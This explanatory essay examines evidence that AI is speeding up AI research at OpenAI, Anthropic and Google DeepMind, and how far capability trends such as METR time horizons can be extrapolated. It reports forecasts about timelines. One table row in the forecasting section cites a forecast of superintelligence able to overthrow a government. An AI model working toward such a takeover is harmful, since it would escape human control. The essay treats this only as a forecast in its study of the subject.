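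By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. At that rate, if 100 people each worked eight hours, their agents would run for a total of 2,480 hours. The agents' total has exceeded the people's only since June. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It measures running time, so an agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to it as one that runs all night and succeeds.

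OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. That small share is only weak evidence that agents do little planning, because decisions take few words. If a 50-word plan leads to 20,000 words of code, planning makes up a quarter of 1 percent of the output, even if an agent did all the planning. More informatively, OpenAI says that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

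The agents have clearly taken over some of the work of keeping experiments running. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown a lot.

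### How often the agents succeed alone

Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, according to the September report, but they often needed help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A small correction would count the same as an idea that made the task possible.

OpenAI's second report on the subject, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent of them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

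Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Inference code is engineering, and a program can test its speed and output, so these failures show that agents still have a lot to improve in execution as well as in ideas.

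Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent is hard to interpret. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of unfamiliar ones. If 22 percent of its tasks are routine, its overall success rate is about 23 percent. If 60 percent are routine, the rate doubles to 46 percent even though the agent hasn't improved.

That is probably not what happened at OpenAI. The company's models improved during those months, and the September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. But the success rate is limited as evidence about originality, because it covers only delegated tasks and researchers may keep the most original work for themselves. OpenAI also left out of the September analysis tasks whose outcome it could not establish, and open-ended research probably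 produces many of those.

Researchers seem to find the agents increasingly useful. At list prices, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the November report. Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000 a day.

### METR's study of Anthropic

A company could hand a lot of work to AI without improving its models any faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

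The main measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's models are also getting close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. METR thinks progress has probably doubled but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

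Outsiders can't easily check this, partly because the acceleration is much clearer in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the latest internal models rule out that reading, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

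Anthropic also had the right to redact the study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which might have shown what AI was contributing, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on both.

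Anthropic's figures also support this. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The similarity of the two estimates makes a simple error by METR less likely, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both rely on Anthropic's data.

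Anthropic uses the factor of two as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Models can improve faster for reasons other than AI doing research, such as better management or a lucky run of human ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other human factors probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration still under way, "perhaps" 80 percent.

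The AI Futures Project used this guess to estimate how much AI alone has sped up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, arrive at about 1.7 times the historical pace. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI is responsible for 80 percent of that increase:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Applying the same calculation to METR's other estimates shows how uncertain the result is:

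| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Total | Due to AI, at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, across analysis choices | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Bottom of the main estimate's interval | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Top of the main estimate's interval | 2.8 | 2.44 |
| Highest, across analysis choices | 2.9 | 2.52 |

The calculation also combines figures for different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80 percent applies to the current acceleration. If progress sped up during the year, AI's current effect could be larger than 1.7. But the 80 percent is a guess based mostly on evidence outsiders can't see, so the result isn't precise to two decimal places.

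### Google DeepMind's steady progress

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that AI wrote most of the company's production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, notes that Google DeepMind listed its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

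About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI could still have written most of the code, because a person can decide what a change should do and leave the AI to write it. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much research it does alone.

The following month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was speaking to the *Financial Times* and did not claim that the process runs on its own. Faisal writes that AI helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults.

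The two accounts may not conflict. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but a company can release several versions of a model quickly without its best model improving any faster. AI may also have been doing useful work that only kept progress steady. Improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so without AI the index might have started to flatten. Or AI's contribution may have grown between the October report and the interview. New index scores could test the last possibility, but Google would need to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI to find out whether AI had been keeping progress steady.

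### Whether AI is supplying the ideas

The most direct answer comes from METR, which reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Some researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI but has not reached full autonomy. Neither account rules out AI suggesting good ideas that people then develop.

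There is an indirect argument that AI must be doing more than routine work. Cotra points out that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and METR found no faster growth in that computing power. Better algorithms and designs would have to supply all of the acceleration, so Cotra estimates that they would need to arrive two to three times as fast.

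Finding them takes experiments as well as labor. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

rate of improvement = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times the labor, meaning each researcher would do ten days' work in a day. That is more useful than ten researchers who need to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

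If researchers work ten times as fast, the speed-up formula implies that AI has accelerated at least 90 percent of what they used to do. That very likely includes some judgment about what to try or what a result means. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If labor counted for 70 percent, improvements could arrive two to three times as fast with only about 2.7 to 4.8 times the labor, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. AI would then need to have accelerated only about 63 to 79 percent of the work, and people could much more easily still be making most of those judgments.

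Self-reports aren't a reliable way to choose between these figures. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants said AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. The difference between speed and value would make sense if AI mostly helps people do more of their less important work.

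Measuring the amount of code has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues from this that researchers' total output more than doubled, even though coding is only part of their job. Kwa assumes that the code is as good and concise as before, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

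By contrast, one reader of Kwa's analysis said their team could test product ideas faster and more cheaply with AI, but found good ones about as often as before. In that case, more code would mean more failed ideas. A company could avoid this by using the time AI saves to think harder about what to build, but a count of code would not show whether it did.

Lifland and colleagues make a bolder inference from the acceleration METR reported. They ran a model of AI progress many times and kept only the runs that matched that acceleration. In the middle of the range of those runs, AI's research taste already equaled that of a median researcher by September 2026. Nobody measured taste directly; this is the level required for their model to reproduce the acceleration. If the model underestimates the gains from faster coding and more experiments, it will overestimate AI's research taste.

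### Whether more experiments can replace better ideas

AI might speed up AI research without having better ideas, if it can test enough ordinary ones. Suppose a team tests 20 ideas a month and finds one that works. If AI lets the team test 200 ideas of the same quality, it would find ten. A researcher with much better judgment could also find ten from only 20 tests, by choosing ideas that work half the time. Someone who saw only the finished model could not tell whether the improvements came from more tests or better ideas.

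Testing 200 ideas takes ten times as many experiments as relying on a researcher with good judgment, so it needs more computing power. It also produces more false successes. If 5 percent of bad ideas look good by luck, the team that tests 200 will find nine or ten false improvements along with its ten real ones, while the researcher will usually find at most one false improvement. Larger experiments would reduce the number of false successes but would need still more computing power.

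Researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so the next 180 are likely to be worse than the first 20. The team might find three or four improvements instead of ten. That would still be far better than one, and worth pursuing for a company with enough chips. But the gain from each extra experiment would keep shrinking unless the AI also learned to propose better ideas.

This strategy suits AI research better than most fields because many ideas can be tested cheaply on small models. But some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and companies can afford few full-scale training runs, so choosing what goes into those runs still requires judgment. The shadow evaluations suggest that agents could also waste many of the small experiments, since they abandoned approaches after tests too weak to show much.

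Improvements that agents find by trying many things could still be original contributions, since people also make discoveries that way. If agents did all of the research without experts, it would be unaided even if most of the ideas were mediocre, but at OpenAI people still decide what to pursue.

Companies could track much more directly where ideas come from. For each change that improved a new model, they could record whether a person or an agent first proposed it, who decided to test it and who recognized that it had worked. They would also need to record the proposals that failed, since an agent that suggests thousands of changes will sometimes be right by luck. They could publish only the totals, which would reveal little about their methods. If agents' proposals succeeded as often as those of experienced researchers, and people no longer had to pick out the good ones, that would be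 strong evidence that AI was supplying ideas as well as carrying them out.

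## How far capability trends can be extrapolated

AI companies don't publish where their models' improvements come from, so forecasters usually extend trends that are easier to measure. The best known is METR's time horizon. Two others are Epoch AI's capability index and the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's value instead.

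Each AI then tries each task several times, and METR (2026) fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80 percent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons, which makes β about 0.86. With that β, an AI with a ten-hour 50 percent horizon would complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 50-hour tasks, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about three minutes. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks.

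GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50 percent, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

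Small differences in doubling time lead to very different forecasts. Starting from a 40-hour week, the horizon would grow like this:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 130 hours | 430 hours |
| 4.3 months | 280 hours | 1,900 hours |
| 3.6 months | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the two-year forecasts range from 11 weeks of work to two years.

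An error in the current horizon matters less to a forecast than an error in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by just over four months.

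Each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally difficult, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Why METR needed harder tasks

To locate an AI's horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. With so few long tasks, the result on one can change the estimate a lot. The human completion times for long tasks are also less reliable, since METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest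 tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The new set has much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because the tasks changed, a comparison with earlier doubling times is only approximate.

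METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and neither the AI nor the contractor needs to know a project's history. In the original study, no model succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out.

Figures from inside the companies suggest that this makes a large difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used capability scores to estimate that the leading 80 percent horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours at the start of September. That was 133 times Naam's estimate for agents at OpenAI, about 12 minutes. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. If 80 percent horizons are still a fifth as long as 50 percent ones, METR's 50 percent horizon of a work week corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of eight hours, or 40 times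 OpenAI's figure. Naam's comparison of the same models gives a ratio of 33.

A gap of that size doesn't make the trend wrong. METR's contractors are new to each task, so they take longer than a company's own researchers would, and researchers may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. A forecast depends on how fast the horizon grows in real work. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But OpenAI reported that unaided success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. On METR's curve, that rise corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months. The two calculations use different periods and success rates, and a change in the tasks researchers delegate could affect both, so the growth rate in real work is still uncertain.

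### Epoch's index and the Remote Labor Index

Epoch AI's capability index uses the same statistical approach as METR, one that examiners developed to score students who sit different tests. The index uses all the scores together to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Unlike METR, Epoch doesn't tie its scale to how long tasks take people, so it can combine many kinds of benchmark. METR used a version of this index in its study of Anthropic.

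Whether an index shows "exponential" growth depends partly on its units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where each step is the same size. If an index rose by ten points with every doubling of the time horizon, a chart of the index could show steady growth while a chart of the time horizon showed exponential growth, although both described the same models.

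Epoch AI also found that progress has sped up on three of its measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work because it gives agents real freelance projects. Evaluators count how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

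A percentage can't keep doubling, so a forecaster might extrapolate the odds of success instead. The odds rose from about 1 to 39 to 0.7 to 1, a 27-fold increase in roughly a year. The same increase over another year would bring the score to 95 percent. But Anthropic's table gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and using that as the latest score lowers the forecast to about 73 percent. Progress to date is clear, but an extrapolation that depends so much on one model is weak evidence about next year. The score also covers only projects whose purpose a client had already decided.

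### Fitting an S-curve

A common objection to all these forecasts is that every exponential eventually flattens. An epidemic grows exponentially until few people are left to infect, so its total number of cases follows an S-curve. In the simplest S-curve, growth slows as the level approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − level/ceiling)

If today's time horizon is 40 hours and the ceiling is 4,000, the growth rate has fallen by only 1 percent from its initial value. If the ceiling is 40,000, it has fallen by 0.1 percent. No measurement of time horizons is precise enough to distinguish these cases. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

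In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown might already have begun. They fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and placed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at June 6, 2025.

They also proposed an explanation in which a model's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning training, each following its own S-curve. Base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, by their estimate, but reasoning training arrived in time to keep the horizon growing. They prove that a simplified product of evenly spaced S-curves grows until the last curve flattens. On this account, the trend continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving.

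The simple S-curve fitted far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But that measure gives most of the weight to the newest models. Missing a five-hour horizon by one hour counts 225 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by four minutes, although the second error is proportionally much larger. METR fitted its exponential so that equal proportional errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

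The next model to appear, probably Claude Opus 4.6, was far above Ge and colleagues' curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours; the previous record was about five. The interval for the new estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, so this single result was less decisive than it looked on a chart. Later results are stronger evidence. In Ge and colleagues' second model, the inflection point for reasoning falls in June 2026, but METR's November update shows no slowdown. A later conference version of Ge and colleagues' paper, *Position*, kept the claim that growth had passed its inflection point.

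The researchers' broader point still holds despite this failure. If progress depends on a series of breakthroughs, past growth can't guarantee another breakthrough. They were mistaken to estimate when growth would slow, because their data could not show this.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

In May 2026, Scott Alexander replied to the S-curve argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential flattens but points out that forecasters often expect this too early. For years, official forecasts predicted that growth in solar power was about to level off, but it continued at the same rate. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilize, but many kept falling.

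Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For example, an engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 kilometers per hour. When nobody understands the process, Alexander falls back on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from one assumption, that an observer comes across the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose the trend is *t* years old and will last *L* years in total. The fraction already over, *t*/*L*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the trend to last at least *s* more years, *L* must be at least *t* + *s*, so the fraction must be no more than *t*/(*t* + *s*). Therefore:

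chance of lasting at least *s* more years = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

A Pareto distribution with exponent 1 gives the same result. Under it, the chance that a trend lasts longer than *x* years is proportional to 1/*x*, so dividing the chance of reaching *t* + *s* years by the chance of reaching *t* gives *t*/(*t* + *s*).

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, so the trend is seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22 percent, as Alexander says. The trend has a one-half chance of lasting at least another seven years, so seven years is its median remaining lifetime. The average is infinite under this distribution because a few trends last extremely long.

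Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the rule to the claim that AGI needs an invention as important as the transformer. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for the next such invention is nine more years, and the chance of it coming within three years is 3/12, or 25 percent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Scott Alexander dates to 2010, the chance within five years is 5/21, or 24 percent. Needing a new paradigm is therefore not a strong reason to think AGI is far off. Alexander also expects companies to exploit a new paradigm quickly, because they already have the chips.

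These calculations are correct, but they depend heavily on when the clock starts:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Rapid growth of language models, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The same problem affects estimates of how long we will wait for a new paradigm. If reasoning training counts as a paradigm, the most recent one arrived two years ago, and there is a 25 percent chance of another within eight months.

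The forecast also depends on the choice of exponent. With an exponent of 2, the chance that the seven-year trend ends within two years is 40 percent, and with an exponent of one half it is 12 percent. Alexander admits not knowing what a Pareto distribution means for AI. An exponent of 1 suits someone with no idea whether trends like this last months or centuries. The rule fails badly when people know the usual lifespan, since it gives an 80-year-old an even chance of living to 160.

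People also don't examine trends at random moments. They write about a trend once it has become impressive, which may be shortly before it ends. If interest in AI grows along with its abilities, most essays about the trend will appear near its end, and the rule will overestimate how much longer the trend will continue.

AI progress depends partly on chips, power and money. Companies have been using more of each every year, but none can grow at the present rate indefinitely. Alexander reports that forecasters who model these limits think the current rate can continue for another few years. Their forecast deserves more weight than Lindy's Law, which Alexander recommends only to people who don't trust such models. The rule is still a useful check on anyone who is sure the trend will end next year, because they need evidence that it is about to change.

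### From time horizons to coding speed

Even if forecasters knew the trend would continue, they would have to decide what level of capability matters. That problem led the AI Futures Project to change its method in August 2026. Its model predicts when companies will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally assumed that AI would reach this level at a certain time horizon.

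*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two weaknesses of extrapolating time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last as companies put more into training, and the forecast depends heavily on the answer.

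The group now prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives:

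| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 |
| Target uplift is 32 | 25 |

Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift from AI of 4x in an April survey, whereas a METR study of programmers found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the uplift, but argues that a constant bias would not hide how fast the uplift is growing.

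Coding uplift has a clearer endpoint than time horizon, but its starting point is much harder to measure. Each forecaster in the group still gives some weight to time horizon, along with coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and the three methods give similar dates. In August the median forecasts from the full model were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would take until after October 2070.

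The agreement between the three methods is somewhat reassuring, but they all estimate only when coding will be automated. An Automated Coder could write the software for any experiment and still need a person to choose which experiment to run.

### From set tasks to original research

Somebody else sets the work in each of these measures. METR writes the tasks, Epoch's index combines benchmarks that people designed, clients commission the freelance projects, and researchers decide what code they need. Extending the trends therefore predicts that AI will complete longer and harder assignments. To predict unaided innovation, the argument needs another premise: *the progress that lets AI complete longer assignments also improves its judgment about what to study, by enough that expert input becomes unnecessary.*

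There is some reason to believe this, because long tasks require judgment too. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since people could divide them up and work in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each step depends on what the earlier ones revealed. An agent given a year to find out why a drug stops working would have to choose dozens of smaller questions itself. An AI that could do this reliably would have much of a researcher's judgment, even though someone else chose the subject.

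Progress could also spread to other kinds of work after a delay. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years at four months each. If judgment followed the same pattern, AI would acquire it later, without needing a separate breakthrough. But the study found that self-driving was improving at only about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, closing a gap of 40 to 100 times would take about nine to eleven years, even if the leading tasks stopped improving.

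Nobody has measured how fast AI models' research judgment is improving, but METR's November update gives an early measure of how good it is. When models were asked to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that strong performance on long, checkable tasks doesn't yet bring equally strong judgment. Repeating the exercise with newer models would begin to show whether the gap is closing.

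### What a trend in originality would measure

Time horizons can't simply be extended to original research, because nobody can say how long a discovery takes a person. METR times only the people who succeed. That works when most skilled programmers can finish a task, but almost everyone who looks for a major discovery fails. Even on METR's existing tasks, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raised estimates of AI's time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. For discoveries, the estimate would depend mostly on the failed attempts.

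A better measure would be the share of attempts that produce an original contribution without expert input. Each new model would get the same budget and a broad field such as plant disease, but no research question. Human scientists would get the same budget for comparison, and specialists would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the work. Researchers would publish every attempt, since a list of successes can grow just because companies run more agents.

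The measure would also have to track expert input, because a count of AI-assisted discoveries could rise quickly whether or not AI was on its way to innovating unaided. In a second set of attempts, agents could ask specialists for help, and researchers would record the hours of help behind each accepted result. Those hours should fall toward zero while the quality of the results holds steady if AI is on its way to innovating unaided, but level off above zero if it will innovate only alongside people.

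Such a trend would be expensive to detect at first, so AI could be improving at original research for some time before anyone could measure it. Suppose one model makes an original contribution in 2 percent of attempts and its successor in 4 percent. By the usual rule of thumb, researchers would need nearly 1,200 attempts by each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. At $3,000 per attempt, the budget each agent had in the shadow evaluations, this would cost about $3.5 million per model, not counting payment for specialists to judge the results. Detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent would take only about 84 attempts by each model.

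## How to weigh the most likely and the least likely futures

Nobody has measured a trend in AI's ability to do original research, so estimates of when it will innovate unaided have to rely on forecasts of other milestones. Those forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because people are forecasting different milestones and partly because they disagree.

### What the forecasts are about

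The November update from Lifland and colleagues covers two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company has roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

In the debate Patel published, Erdil and Kokotajlo gave probabilities for an intelligence explosion. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) also interviewed the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board.

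The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that, within a cost limit, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares the company's staff with the American public.

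| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
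| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as defined above | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
| Anthropic's staff | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% of respondents expect it |
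| US adults | The same | 39% of respondents expect it |

The percentages from the two surveys in the last rows are shares of people who expect an event, not probabilities. If everyone in a group thinks an event is 60 percent likely, the share who expect it is 100 percent.

A Nobel-level discovery is also a much narrower milestone than AGI. AI could make one in a single field, with people choosing the question and checking the answer, while AGI, as the institute defines it, has to do well in every occupation. Anthropic's staff and the institute's experts could therefore both be right.

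The two-decade gap between the institute's experts and Lifland and colleagues is mostly real disagreement, which definitions don't explain. Lifland and colleagues give the earlier date even though their milestone is harder, since AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would beat most professionals too. The institute's question does add some delay, because it asks when more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. But it also asks respondents to assume that this happens before 2100, which makes their dates earlier. Someone who thinks that only 80 percent likely would give a median year by which they see just a 40 percent chance. The survey also came before the mathematical results of the autumn, which changed some people's minds.

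Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely an explosion is, though less than their reputations suggest. Erdil puts the chance at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise that to even odds. Both think the situation calls for a serious plan whether or not an explosion is coming.

Asking forecasters to assume that some other event has happened can show where they disagree. In an August 2025 survey, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, would accelerate threefold by 2029. Experts said 20 percent and superforecasters 8 percent. When they assumed that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the figures were 20.5 and 18 percent. The two groups had mainly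 disagreed about whether such AI would arrive, and much less about what would follow.

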